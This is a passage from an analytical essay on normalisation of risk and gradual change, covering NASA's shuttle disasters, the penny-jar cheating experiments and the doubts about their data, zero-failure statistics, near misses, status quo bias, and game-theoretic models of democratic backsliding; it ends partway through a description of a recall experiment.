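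A more general criticism is that Vaughan built her theory backwards from a disaster. Tracing the history of the part that destroyed a shuttle is likely to turn up warnings that somebody explained away. But shuttles came back from every mission with anomalies, and NASA accepted many of them without losing a crew. To find out how dangerous such acceptance is, a researcher would have to list all the anomalies that an organisation accepted in a given year and count how many ended badly. Vaughan instead reconstructed what engineers knew before each launch, which guards against blaming them for missing what became obvious only later. That makes her account of how the limit moved more credible, but it doesn't show how often a moving limit leads to an accident.

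### Columbia

In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*. During launch, a piece of insulating foam fell off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. The damage caused the shuttle to break apart on re-entry, killing all seven people on board. The shuttle's designers had not expected foam to cause trouble, but it had been coming off for years. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compares the engineers' growing body of experience to an "elastic waistband" that stretched to hold larger and larger departures from the design.

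After *Challenger*, NASA began to label familiar problems "in-family" so that staff could concentrate on unfamiliar ones. This reform made it easier to accept warning signs. Foam strikes were familiar, so they got less attention. In October 2002 a large piece of foam hit part of a booster. Managers gave the incident a lower status than earlier losses of foam from the same place. They set a deadline for corrective action that fell after the next launch, then postponed it until after *Columbia*'s flight.

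Seventeen years had passed since *Challenger*, long enough for many people to leave and for others to forget. Vaughan says it is impossible to know how much forgetting contributed, and she gives other reasons the reforms did not last. NASA set up a new safety office but did not give it the direct authority the Rogers Commission had called for. Safety staff at the individual centers still got their money from the activities they were supposed to check. Decisions by Congress and the White House also undid some improvements, and staff cuts weakened NASA's oversight of contractors just as it came to rely on them more.

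At least some people at NASA remembered *Challenger* well. Vaughan told Columbia Magazine that at a lunch after the Board published its report, a woman burst into tears and said, "I can't believe we did this again." Remembering the O-rings had not been enough to make people see foam as the same kind of problem.

*Columbia* is better evidence for Vaughan's theory than *Challenger*, because it happened seven years after her book came out. However, it is not an independent test, because Vaughan joined the Board's staff and wrote a chapter of its report, as she recounts in *NASA Revisited*. Investigators also looked into the history of the foam because a shuttle had crashed, so the objection about working backwards from disasters still applies.

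Acceptance seems to have been more complete for foam than for the O-rings, since the Board found no record of growing alarm like the one Boisjoly and his colleagues left. But some of that acceptance did not come from getting used to foam strikes. NASA had expected damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles since before the first launch and had budgeted for replacing them, so engineers could treat foam damage to the tiles as part of the maintenance they already did.

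### Drift under pressure

An organisation can also move towards danger without anyone changing their mind about what is normal. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen gave the best-known account of this in 1997. He pictured everyday work as taking place within three boundaries. If the organisation crosses the first, it runs out of money; if it crosses the second, its staff have more work than they can manage; and if it crosses the third, it has an accident.

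Managers feel the first boundary all the time and push for savings, while staff feel the second and look for easier ways to do the job. Both pressures tend to move practice towards the third boundary, which is much harder to see. A system with several layers of protection usually survives when someone weakens one of them, so people get little warning. Each person makes a sensible local adjustment, and an accident may happen only when several adjustments coincide.

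Suppose a maintenance crew cuts a forty-minute inspection to twenty minutes to get trains out on time. In Rasmussen's account, the crew may still believe the manual is right to require forty minutes. In Vaughan's, they have come to regard twenty minutes as a proper inspection. One way to tell the difference is to give them more time. If they go back to forty minutes, pressure was probably the cause, but if they stay at twenty, their standard may have changed. Pressure and changed standards can also reinforce each other, since a crew that starts shortening inspections under pressure may later come to think nothing is wrong with doing so.

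In March 1983, less than a week before a launch, NASA waived its requirement for a backup seal in the booster joint. Two managers told the Rogers Commission that the purpose was to let that flight go ahead, although the official who signed the waiver denied any connection. Twenty years later, delays from other repairs had left no slack before a February 2004 deadline for a space station launch. Vaughan includes such pressure in her explanation and calls it the "culture of production". She argues that NASA's schedule and budget left no room for a thorough study of a problem that the shuttle seemed to be surviving. A new manager who had not had time to get used to the seal damage would have faced the same deadline.

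Rasmussen's model is useful for thinking about causes but difficult to test. Nobody can measure how close an organisation is to the safety boundary before it crosses that boundary, and after an accident it is easy to say that practice must have drifted.

### Cheating by forty cents at a time

Case studies make it hard to separate the effect of small steps from the effects of deadlines, hierarchy and missing information. An experiment can separate them by giving two groups the same final situation and varying only how they reach it. Gino and Bazerman (2009) reported four such experiments in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*.

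In the first study, 76 people looked at photographs of a jar of pennies and decided whether to approve someone else's estimate of the money inside. To approve it, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10 per cent. They earned 4 per cent of every estimate they approved. The computer checked one estimate in ten, and they lost $5 if it was too far out. Approving a $14 estimate for a jar that held $10 was therefore worth about six cents on average, so people had only a slight financial reason to approve it.

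The jar always held about $10. Half the participants saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, then a jump to $14. The others saw the estimate rise by about 40 cents a round until it reached $14. For the last six rounds, both groups saw the same estimates. People in the gradual group approved 52 per cent of these estimates, compared with 24 per cent in the abrupt group.

The people who faced the sudden jump also became more tolerant. Only 3 per cent approved the first $14 estimate, but 37 per cent approved the sixth. Gino and Bazerman suggest that these participants may have adapted to the cheating or begun to doubt their own judgement.

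The second experiment tested whether people believed the estimates they approved. After twelve rounds, its 74 participants made their own estimates and earned money only if they were within 10 per cent of the true amount. The gradual group had again approved more of the inflated estimates than the abrupt group, 43 per cent against 12 per cent. Their own estimates averaged $11.14, compared with $10.23 in the abrupt group. If these figures are right, the slow rise had distorted people's idea of how much was in the jar, but not enough for $14 to seem an honest estimate.

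The design does not isolate the effect of gradual change. The gradual group had seen more inflated estimates by round eleven, so they may have responded to the amount of inflation rather than its pace. Counting pennies in a photograph is also difficult, so someone who keeps seeing higher figures might reasonably revise a guess upwards.

A bigger problem is that the results may not be real. On the Many Co-Authors page for *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, where researchers who worked with Gino account for their joint data, Bazerman reports that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments. He says he never had the raw data and lacks what he would need to reproduce the results. In February 2025 he added that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative experiment from the paper, which did not confirm the original finding. He no longer stands by the paper's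 claims.

Gino's other work makes the original data harder to trust. *Clusterfake*, by Data Colada, a group of researchers who investigate suspicious data, presents evidence of fraud in a 2012 paper on honesty that she wrote with Bazerman and others. It was one of four papers the group reported to Harvard. The journal had already retracted it in 2021 because of fabricated data in a different experiment. A Harvard investigation concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct "intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly", according to *Results of Harvard internal investigation*, a repost of a report from Science. Gino sued the university. None of this shows that anyone fabricated the penny-jar data, but a failed replication and missing raw data are reason enough not to rely on them.

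Related experiments do little to fill the gap. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes work by Welsh and colleagues, including an experiment with 73 students, in which people were more likely to engage in misconduct when the rewards grew gradually. This work concerns people's own behaviour, and someone who gives in to temptation can still be strict with others. *Why financial executives do bad things* is closer to the situation of NASA's reviewers, because its participants were auditors assessing other people's decisions about reporting earnings. The auditors did not react to whether the misreporting had built up through small steps, but they did see a higher risk of fraud when the chief financial officer set a negative tone.

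## When is getting used to a change a mistake?

People are often right to relax after good experience. A hospital that watched its surgeons as closely in their tenth year as in their first would waste much effort. An engineer who worries less after twenty safe flights may simply have learned something, and so may a programmer who checks an AI agent's work less after months without an error. These cases are a serious objection to the view that getting used to a change is a failing. A critic who calls it a mistake has to show that the experience did not justify the confidence, or that people have ended up with something they had good reason to refuse.

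### How much does a clean record prove?

Suppose a system has worked n times without failing. If each use independently fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n, because (1 − p)^n is roughly e^(−pn) and e^(−3) is about 0.05. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this approximation to surgeons who have treated more than thirty patients without seeing a particular complication.

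Before *Challenger*'s last flight, NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing a shuttle. The shortcut gives 3/24, or 12.5 per cent. The exact formula, which is better for so few flights, gives 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or 11.7 per cent. From the flight record alone, NASA could not rule out losing more than one shuttle in nine flights.

People at NASA believed the risk was far lower, but they disagreed about how much lower. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the Rogers Commission's report, Feynman described estimates ranging from about 1 in 100 per flight, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. The 24 safe flights did little to show which estimate was right. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79 per cent if the engineers were right and almost 100 per cent if the managers were. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally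 likely should therefore have been only 56 per cent confident in the managers' figure after those flights. To support 1 in 100,000 from flights alone, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss, or one a day for about 820 years.

NASA's later analysis suggests that it had been lucky. According to collectSPACE, a safety office at the Johnson Space Center estimated in 2011 that the risk of disaster was 1 in 9 for each of the first nine shuttle flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen, the last of which was *Challenger*'s final flight. At those odds, NASA had about a 7 per cent chance of completing the first 24 flights without a disaster.

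The formula also requires every trial to test the same thing. Only four of the 24 launches took place in cool weather, and four successes leave an upper bound of 53 per cent on the chance of failure. None of the 24 was as cold as Challenger's final launch. A count of lost shuttles leaves out the damaged O-rings, which were evidence of danger even on flights that landed safely.

But people usually know more than the count, and that knowledge can justify relaxing sooner than the 3/n rule implies. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for X-rays that has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule gives an upper bound of 1.8 per cent on the risk, twelve times the old agent's known risk of 0.15 per cent. But suppose doctors had expected the new agent to be about as safe as the old one, and had been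 95 per cent sure that its risk was below 0.75 per cent. Winkler and colleagues calculate that after 167 patients with no serious reactions, these doctors should put the risk at 0.022 per cent, about a seventh of their original estimate.

The drop was that large because the doctors gave their first opinion only about as much weight as having already seen 28 patients. If they had given it the weight of 5,000 patients, the same 167 patients would have lowered their estimate only from 0.15 to 0.145 per cent. So two sensible people can see the same year pass without incident and relax by very different amounts. A critic who thinks one of them has relaxed too much needs to say what that person had reason to believe at the start.

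Assuming the worst that the record allows is not always safer, either. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had correctly cleared about 13,000 others. When Winkler and colleagues used the cautious-looking figure of 3/13,000 as the rate of false alarms, they calculated a 1.8 per cent chance that she had the disorder. This made the illness seem less likely than their own best estimate of the rate did, which gave a 5.3 per cent chance.

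### Lucky escapes

Good outcomes can mislead people most when they result from chance. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure or a near miss, in which luck helped to avert a failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one who had failed.

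In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about a near miss. That group was more willing to choose the risky option. Dillon and Tinsley argue that the danger felt smaller to them, although the calculated risk had not changed.

This is fairly good evidence of a mistake, because both groups already had the figures and one escape should hardly alter them. A single escape is also weak grounds for concluding that the equipment was tougher than the figures implied, though a participant could have read the extra paragraph as a hint of that. The experiment is weaker evidence about getting used to danger over years, because people read about the escape once and made a hypothetical choice soon afterwards.

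The description of a near miss also affects how people respond to it. In *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, Schneier (2015) quotes the abstract of later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin. In that work, people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Both descriptions are accurate, so an organisation can keep a truthful log of its near misses and still find it reassuring.

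### Would people accept the whole change at once?

It helps to ask whether people would have accepted the whole loss of control if someone had proposed it all at once, because a failure rate cannot show whether they should mind having less say.

Imagine a housing cooperative whose members vote on twenty matters a year. Each year the board takes over one of them, and after fifteen years the members vote on five. The small steps could have made a difference only if the members would have refused at the outset to go straight from twenty to five. In that case, the gradual change may have kept them from objecting.

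But the members could reasonably refuse the whole change at once and still accept it in stages. They might let the board handle repairs, see that it does this well, and only then trust it with the budget. Unlike an all-at-once offer, moving in stages lets people learn as they go and stop. This defence works only if the members checked the results and could still have taken the powers back in year ten.

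Their refusal might also be a bias. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. As an example, they cite a survey in which California electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with reliable power, 60.2 per cent preferred what they had, and only 5.7 per cent wanted the cheaper, less reliable service the other group received. Among customers with unreliable power, 58.3 per cent preferred what they had, and 5.8 per cent wanted the reliable service.

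If the company had let the good service slowly deteriorate, a whole-change test at the start would have found strong opposition, and a survey at the end might have found contentment. Neither answer is obviously right. Customers were also not assigned to the two groups at random, so the groups may have differed from the beginning. People who live with power cuts may also have bought generators.

Bostrom and Ord's test is meant to detect this bias. If people think that changing something in one direction would be bad, and that changing it in the opposite direction would be bad too, they should explain why the present level is better than those on either side. Few possible levels are better than all those near them, so it would be a coincidence if the current one were. People who cannot give a reason may be favouring the current level because it is current.

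Someone could ask the cooperative's members who object to losing votes whether they would like more than twenty. If they would, their objection is not status quo bias, because they want more control than they have. If they want neither more nor fewer, they might still have a good reason. For example, attendance might collapse if there were more meetings, and a board with more power might be hard to remove. Bostrom and Ord accept that the difficulty of switching, or the risk of a bad outcome, can justify keeping things as they are. They also accept that evolution has probably made the human heart about the right size for the body. Wanting neither more nor fewer votes therefore shifts the burden of proof to the members, but it doesn't show that they are biased.

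Bostrom and Ord point out in a footnote that the test is less conclusive for large changes, because a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain a best level. It would be odd if twenty votes were better than both nineteen and twenty-one, but much less odd if twenty were better than both five and thirty-five. The test is therefore weakest for the large accumulated changes that worry people about creeping normality. Refusing a change looks most like bias when people reject small moves in both directions and can't say why.

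Bostrom and Ord defend using medicine to raise human intelligence, and their argument ends with a series of small steps. They imagine that a poison in the water supply causes mild brain damage, and that people take a permanent therapy to offset it. Years later the poison disappears, which leaves everyone more intelligent than before. They reason that surely nobody would add new poison to prevent this, so the therapy would have been good even without the poison. In a footnote, they repeat the cycle until people are far more intelligent than today, and ask at which point anyone should have stopped.

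A board could ask its members the same question about their votes. The argument is sound if each step is an improvement and the benefits don't undermine one another, but not if each step was merely too small to be worth opposing.

### Wants that shrink to fit

Asking the members after fifteen years would not settle the matter either, because they may want less by then. The philosopher Jon Elster called such wants adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable behind his title, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster argued that the fox's lack of interest is a poor reason for denying it grapes, since it lost interest because it could not reach them.

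For Elster, adaptive preferences form without the person intending it, because the alternative is out of reach. Other wants change with circumstances without being adaptive in this sense. Someone may deliberately train herself to want less, knowing what she is giving up. Someone else may try both ways of living and find she prefers the one with less choice.

One way to tell adaptation from learning is to offer people back what they lost. Suppose the board offers to return the fifteen votes. If the members start coming to meetings again, their earlier indifference was probably an adaptation to having no choice. If they use the votes for a year and then hand them back, they have more likely learned that the board does the job well. An outright refusal is harder to interpret, because members who have not read a set of accounts for ten years may feel unable to vote on the budget.

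### Remembering a better past than there was

People's baselines can be too high as well as too low. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) collected 177 questions that pollsters had put to about 220,000 Americans between 1949 and 2019 on whether other people's morality had changed. On 84 per cent of the questions, a majority said it had got worse. Answers from 59 other countries were similar.

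If morality had really been falling all that time, people should have described the behaviour around them as worse in later surveys. Mastroianni and Gilbert found 107 questions about current behaviour that pollsters had repeated at least ten years apart, and about 4.5 million people had answered them in all. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 per cent of the variation in answers.

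A shifting baseline could also produce this result. People in 1942 and 2022 could both have called the traffic in Los Angeles heavy even if it had grown enormously in between. Mastroianni and Gilbert raise this objection themselves, and reply that most of their questions were about specific acts, such as whether someone had mugged the respondent or whether the respondent had let a stranger go ahead in a queue. The meaning of such questions changes little over time. People may still misreport these acts, but it would be surprising if their errors cancelled out a steady decline for decades.

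The researchers suggest that people hear more bad news than good about strangers, and that bad memories fade faster than good ones. If so, people should see less decline among those they know, and none before they were born. A survey of 387 Americans fits the second prediction. On a seven-point scale of kindness and honesty, they rated people in 2021 at 4.27 on average, people in the year of their own birth at 5.13, and people twenty years before that at 5.14. In another survey, people thought the individuals they knew had improved since 2005. Neither result proves the explanation, but together they make it hard to treat memories of better times as evidence of a real decline.

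A person can have both this illusion and generational amnesia. A fisher may be unaware that grouper were once common but believe that fishers used to be more honest.

### When bad cases become rare

People's standards can also become stricter as conditions improve. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, asked 84 students to act as an ethics board and approve or reject 240 proposed experiments. For half the students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4 per cent. These students began to reject borderline proposals of a kind they had earlier approved, such as giving people a plant that causes itching and presenting it as a remedy.

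The same thing happened with coloured dots. As blue dots became rare, people started to call purplish ones blue, even when the researchers told them to be consistent and offered them money for it. In a reverse experiment, blue dots became more common, and people became less likely to call an in-between dot blue. If this holds for wrongdoing, people will stop counting mild abuses as abuses when serious ones become more common, which is acclimatisation. But the reverse experiment had only 22 participants and used only dots.

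In another of the dot experiments, Levari and colleagues made blue dots rarer gradually for some people and suddenly for others, and found no significant difference between the two groups. What people had recently seen affected their judgments, but the speed of the change did not seem to. This is some evidence against creeping normality, but the experiment had only 37 participants and lasted a single session, so it does not show that small steps never matter in politics.

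Feedback can reverse the effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, told people after each dot whether they had been right, and people called fewer in-between dots blue as blue became rare. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, doubt that the effect is universal, partly because other researchers have found it in judgements of women's bodies but not of men's. Citizens judging whether a new law is an abuse of power rarely get quick and reliable feedback, so the experiments without feedback are probably the closer comparison.

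It is sometimes right for a standard to shift. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper should accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run out, but a radiologist should not start to see tumours in healthy tissue because tumours have become rare. The shopper only needs the best banana available, but the radiologist's standard has to stay fixed because whether a patient is ill does not depend on the other patients that week.

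### Why memory is not enough

Papworth and colleagues could check what the Yorkshire villagers believed about their birds against animal counts. Anyone who claims that a baseline has shifted elsewhere needs a similar record that doesn't depend on memory, preferably one made at the time. The minutes from the cooperative's first year would do, because they list the twenty matters on which members voted.

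A record of past judgements is less useful, because the standard behind them may have changed. An ethics board that rejected 30 per cent of proposals in both 2005 and 2025 might have received equally bad proposals in both years, or it might have become stricter as the proposals improved. If it kept the proposals themselves, it could remove the dates, mix some from 2005 with new ones, and see whether its members still made the same decisions about the old ones.

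## How can small steps protect a leader who weakens democracy?

Citizens with perfect records of how their courts used to work might still fail to stop a leader who weakens those courts bit by bit. Political scientists have built mathematical models of how this could happen even if most citizens would rather keep their democracy intact. A leader may lower people's expectations, hide the purpose of the early steps, or use those steps to become harder to remove. Only lowering expectations changes the standard by which people judge the leader, and that change is sudden.

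### A large threat and a smaller act

In May 2018 Matteo Salvini, who led Italy's League party, wanted Paolo Savona as finance minister. Savona had written a plan for Italy to leave the euro, and President Sergio Mattarella refused to appoint him. Salvini could have gone as far as seeking Mattarella's impeachment, but a less controversial figure got the job. Grillo and Prato report in *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding* that Salvini's approval rating rose by 9 percentage points during the clash, although Mattarella remained well ahead of him. As deputy prime minister, Salvini opened investigations into judges who had ruled against him and threatened to remove a critical journalist's police protection. The rulings stood and the journalist kept the protection. Support for Salvini's party almost doubled in little over a year.

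Grillo and Prato think voters may reward such a leader out of relief. In their model, a leader first decides whether to challenge a democratic norm. A leader who does so then chooses how far to go, from a partial retreat to full escalation. Citizens form their expectations between these two decisions. Each citizen then gives the leader a score:

score = u + η(u − r), where u = θ(1 + cd) − cd.

Here u is how good the outcome is for her. Her view of the leader's policies is θ (theta), positive if she likes their direction and negative if she doesn't. The variable c is 1 if the leader challenges the norm and 0 otherwise. The severity of what follows is d, which is 1 for full escalation and smaller for a retreat, but never zero, because even an abandoned challenge does some damage. The term θ(1 + cd) is the value she puts on the leader's policies, which become more extreme as the leader escapes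 constraints. The cd subtracted at the end is the harm to democracy, which everyone dislikes.

Her reference point, r, is the u she expects once she has seen whether the leader challenges the norm. She feels relief if the outcome is better than r and disappointment if it is worse. The weight she gives to these feelings is η (eta). She supports the leader if the score is zero or more.

For example, a citizen might slightly dislike the leader's policies (θ = −0.05) and have η = 1. If the leader leaves the norm alone, the citizen gets the −0.05 she expected and withholds her support. If the leader challenges the norm, she might think a partial retreat (d = 0.2) and full escalation (d = 1) equally likely. The retreat would give her −0.26 and the escalation −1.1, so her reference point would be the average, −0.68.

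| What the leader does | Outcome (u) | Expected (r) | Relief or disappointment (u − r) | Score | Does she support the leader? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves the norm alone | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | No |
| Challenges it, then partly retreats | −0.26 | −0.68 | +0.42 | 0.16 | Yes |
| Challenges it, then fully escalates | −1.10 | −0.68 | −0.42 | −1.52 | No |

After the retreat she is worse off than if the leader had never made the challenge, yet she now supports the leader. If everyone had her expectations and her η, the leader would gain all the citizens with θ between −0.25 and 0 by retreating, and would lose all those with θ between 0 and about 0.58 by escalating fully.

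The equal odds are an illustration, not the model's equilibrium. In equilibrium, citizens' expectations have to match what leaders do, so the threat works only if some leaders would carry it out. With these numbers, the citizen must have put the chance of full escalation at about 31 per cent or more to support a leader who retreats. The main version of the model also excludes retreats as mild as 0.2 when η is 1. Grillo and Prato cover those in an appendix, where their main result becomes stronger.

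This is relief after a scare, which is very different from slow habituation. People's standard drops at once, before most of the damage has happened, because the threat alarms them. A citizen who had got used to attacks on judges would not be frightened by a new one, and so would feel little relief when it came to nothing. Grillo and Prato also modelled habituation, with each challenge dulling the reaction to the next, and found that it discourages leaders from retreating. A leader exploits relief by making a large threat and then doing something smaller, rather than by taking a series of steps that nobody notices.

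Voters' relief affects leaders in opposite ways. Some who would have escalated fully now back down to gain the extra support. Others, who would have left the norm alone for fear of losing votes, now challenge it. Even leaders who would personally prefer to respect democracy can do this if relief matters enough to voters and voters are unsure enough about the leader.

The strategy is more attractive when people are unsure what the leader wants, because they have to fear that the leader will escalate and then be pleasantly surprised when that doesn't happen. Grillo and Prato therefore expect more of these challenges where parties no longer tie their leaders to a programme. Salvini had moved the League away from regional autonomy towards a vaguer nationalism that he broadcast on his own social media accounts, so the party's old programme was a poor guide to what he would do.

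Polarised voters, who care mainly about which side wins, react less to what a leader does to democracy. Leaders who want to escalate then have less to lose, but backing down from a threat also wins fewer votes from relieved voters, so leaders have less reason to make a threat only to back down. When relief is important and voters are very unsure about the leader, polarisation can therefore make challenges to democracy rarer but more severe. In a preliminary check of sixteen Western democracies, Grillo and Prato found that more polarised countries tended to have fewer mild declines in a standard index of democracy between 2009 and 2019, and a greater number of severe ones. With so few countries, other differences between them could easily explain this.

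Stronger courts and parliaments can also limit the damage when a leader starts a challenge and then abandons it. This can make full escalation less likely, but it can also give the leader less to lose by making the threat.

The main evidence for the model is a few episodes in which popularity fell after a challenge and recovered after a retreat. In 2019 Boris Johnson's government suspended the British Parliament for five weeks, then accepted a Supreme Court ruling that the suspension was unlawful. The same year, Turkey's electoral council annulled the opposition's narrow win in Istanbul, and President Erdoğan accepted the result when the opposition won the rerun. In 2016 Poland's ruling party, Law and Justice (PiS), let a near-total ban on abortion advance in parliament, then dropped it after mass protests.

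| Leader or party | Measure | Before | After the challenge | After the retreat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Johnson | Net approval | −7% | −18% | +2% |
| Erdoğan | Net approval | −2.2% | −6.6% | +1.3% |
| PiS | Party support | about 40% | 35% | 38% |

I find these figures suggestive at best. Johnson had also agreed a new Brexit deal with the EU by the time his rating turned positive. Salvini became interior minister between the two polls that show his 9-point rise, and new ministers are often popular at first. PiS recovered most of the support it had lost but made no net gain. Approval ratings also do not measure what people had feared, so they cannot show whether relief caused a recovery.

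### Steps with an innocent explanation

A leader who wants people to feel relief has to alarm them first. A leader can also survive by starting with steps that a harmless government might take. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, 2025) models voters who firmly oppose authoritarian rule but are unsure what their government intends. It may be run by ideologues, who want to reform an institution only for the policies this would allow, or by closet autocrats, who will later use the same reform to take more power. If both would propose the same reform, voters can't tell from the proposal which kind of government they have.

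Grillo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Theories of Democratic Backsliding*, give a simplified version that makes it possible to work out how much voters will risk. Suppose voters want policy to change by an amount b, and put the chance that the government is a closet autocrat at a. The government proposes a reform of size s. If they keep it in office, policy moves by s, and they lose (s − b)² because this is not quite the policy they wanted. They lose a further s² if the government turns out to be autocratic. If they replace it, policy stays where it was and they lose b². On average, they do at least as well by keeping the government as long as

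s ≤ 2b/(1 + a).

When b is 0.3 and a is 0.2, voters accept any reform up to 0.5, so a closet autocrat can propose exactly 0.5. If voters then keep the government, they lose 0.04 if it is an ideologue and 0.29 if it is an autocrat. Their average loss is 0.09, the same as if they had changed the government, so they are not being careless. But one time in five, they will have kept an autocrat and will regret it. If they had thought an autocrat as likely as not, they would have accepted reforms only up to 0.4.

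People who think backsliding could not happen in their country will accept larger reforms. Grillo and colleagues conclude that, other things being equal, established democracies may be more exposed to backsliding for this reason. Their citizens may never have seen democracy weakened, so getting used to it would not explain why they accept the reforms.

In Poland, the governing party PiS had an unusually good innocent explanation for replacing judges with its own sympathisers. *Transitional justice and authoritarian backsliding* (Nalepa, 2020) describes how parliament had passed laws to expose judges who had collaborated with the communist authorities, but the Constitutional Tribunal struck the laws down. The judiciary was therefore still almost untouched when PiS took office in 2015, and the party could present its changes as the overdue removal of communists. When protesters interrupted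 President Andrzej Duda in 2018 with chants of "Constitution!", he replied that most people in the region felt threatened by Supreme Court judges who had sentenced members of the opposition under martial law.

A sincere anti-communist might have pushed for many of the same changes. In Nalepa's survey data, people strongly committed to the rule of law could still approve of PiS, particularly if they saw the court reforms as part of a delayed reckoning with communism. She also found that Polish politics had become more polarised, which supports the rival explanation that voters may recognise an autocrat and still prefer one from their own side.

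Uncertainty and loyalty are hard to separate as explanations, because people may believe a party's innocent account of its actions only when they like the party. In the Polish experiment reported in *Are Citizens Vigilant of Changing the Balance of Power*, supporters of the party proposing to change checks and balances thought its intentions were benign, while opponents thought they were malicious. Supporters of both governing and opposition parties showed this pattern. Chiopris and colleagues' own survey experiment in Poland supports their model, but uncertainty may partly result from loyalty.

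Experts can have the same difficulty as voters. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says that people trying to defend democracy often disagree about whether there is a threat, because they are better prepared for coups than for changes made through seemingly legal means. A warning from a watchdog may not settle the question either. The University of Chicago's *When oversight is contested, citizens are less likely to hold incumbents accountable* describes a model by Robert Gulotty and Zhaotian Luo in which citizens who hear of a controversy must still judge whether it gives them enough reason to act.

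A closet autocrat does best to start with ambiguous steps and leave the unmistakable ones until after re-election. The size of a step matters less than whether an honest government might also take it. A sweeping court reform with a plausible purpose could escape suspicion, while arresting a single opposition candidate might reveal the leader's aims. An emergency can provide such a purpose. *Democratic backsliding in times of crisis*, by Jelnov and Senkov, models a restriction that might be a sensible response to a crisis but becomes the start of authoritarian rule if the leader has dictatorial aims and neither citizens nor the opposition protest.

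### Steps that make the leader harder to remove

Even when voters know what a leader is doing, they may let the early steps pass, or they may oppose them and find that they can no longer vote the leader out. Luo and Przeworski (2023), in *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities*, model a leader whom voters can at first remove. Each attack on the electoral system raises the chance that the leader stays in office after losing voters' support. Voters in this model value democracy only because it lets them replace a leader with someone better.

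Suppose each attack on democracy adds 20 percentage points to the leader's chance of staying in power when voters try to remove them. Before the first attack, voters are certain to succeed. After one attack they have an 80 per cent chance, and after four they have a 20 per cent chance. Voters may be much angrier by then, but they are less likely to remove the leader.

Whether voters object early depends on who would replace the leader. If they like the challenger's policies even less, removing the leader means accepting worse policies now to keep the power to vote leaders out, which they may need later. Voters who find the leader very appealing don't expect to need that power, so they knowingly consent to each attack on democracy. Luo and Przeworski call this path "populism". On the other path, "polarization", voters find the leader so unattractive that they oppose the leader whoever the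 challenger is. The leader then has nothing to gain from restraint and can stay in office only by weakening elections further.

Democracy is safest between these extremes, where leaders can hope to win fairly but voters would still punish an attack on democracy. Even there, voters have to let a more appealing leader gain some security in office. On both paths, voters still remember how elections used to work.

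The model has no ranking of kinds of attack, but it suggests that a leader is better off starting with those that most hinder removal, such as changes to electoral districts or control of the election authority. Unpopular measures that do not help the leader stay in office can wait. Voters who recognize a closet autocrat too late may still be able to remove the leader at the next election, but they may not be able to after enough attacks that make removal harder.

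A party with an electoral advantage can still lose, as Hungary's Fidesz did in 2026. *Professor Przeworski*, a European Center for Populism Studies interview with one of the model's creators, cites Poland and Brazil as other countries where democracy corrected itself. He thinks people may tolerate small transgressions, but that attempts to usurp power eventually meet resistance.

### What a leader would do first

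A new leader might want to silence a hostile television channel, force older judges to retire and control the election commission. If the leader threatened to close every private broadcaster and then withdrew only one channel's licence, people might accept this out of relief. A leader who wanted to hide these aims would start with the judges, because governments also change retirement ages for ordinary reasons. A leader who mainly wanted to avoid being removed from office would start with the election commission, even if that looked bad.

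These plans can conflict. A threat to close every broadcaster may produce relief later, but it also gives voters reason to suspect that the leader is an autocrat, which makes retiring the judges look less innocent. Capturing the election commission through a dull administrative reform would be easier to combine with hidden aims. In the Polish experiment, people were less suspicious of an administrative reform than of changes to checks and balances.

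If people acquiesced mainly because of creeping normality, the leader should instead take steps of similar size and leave people time to adjust between them. The order of steps could therefore help to tell these explanations apart. In *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, Yeung (2025) varied this order in an experiment with 4,234 Americans.

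## Do voters accept democratic erosion because they are used to it?

Yeung asked participants to imagine a governor of their state who shared their views on taxes, school funding, immigration and marijuana. For Democrats and Republicans, the governor also belonged to their own party. Participants then read about six things the governor did, set three months apart. After each one, they said whether they would vote for a recall, a procedure in nineteen American states that lets voters remove a governor before the term ends.

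Another 1,568 Americans had already rated how much various acts would harm democracy, and Yeung used their answers to rank the six. From least to most harmful, the governor:

1. barred election officials from accepting money from non-partisan organisations that help to run elections
2. supervised police investigations of politicians and their associates
3. banned rallies in the state capital by extremists from the other party
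4. ruled by executive order when the other party's legislators did not pass the laws the governor wanted
5. signed a redistricting plan that gave the governor's party extra seats although it had fallen in the polls
6. proposed to abolish the bipartisan election commission, so that the governor's party would have more control over elections

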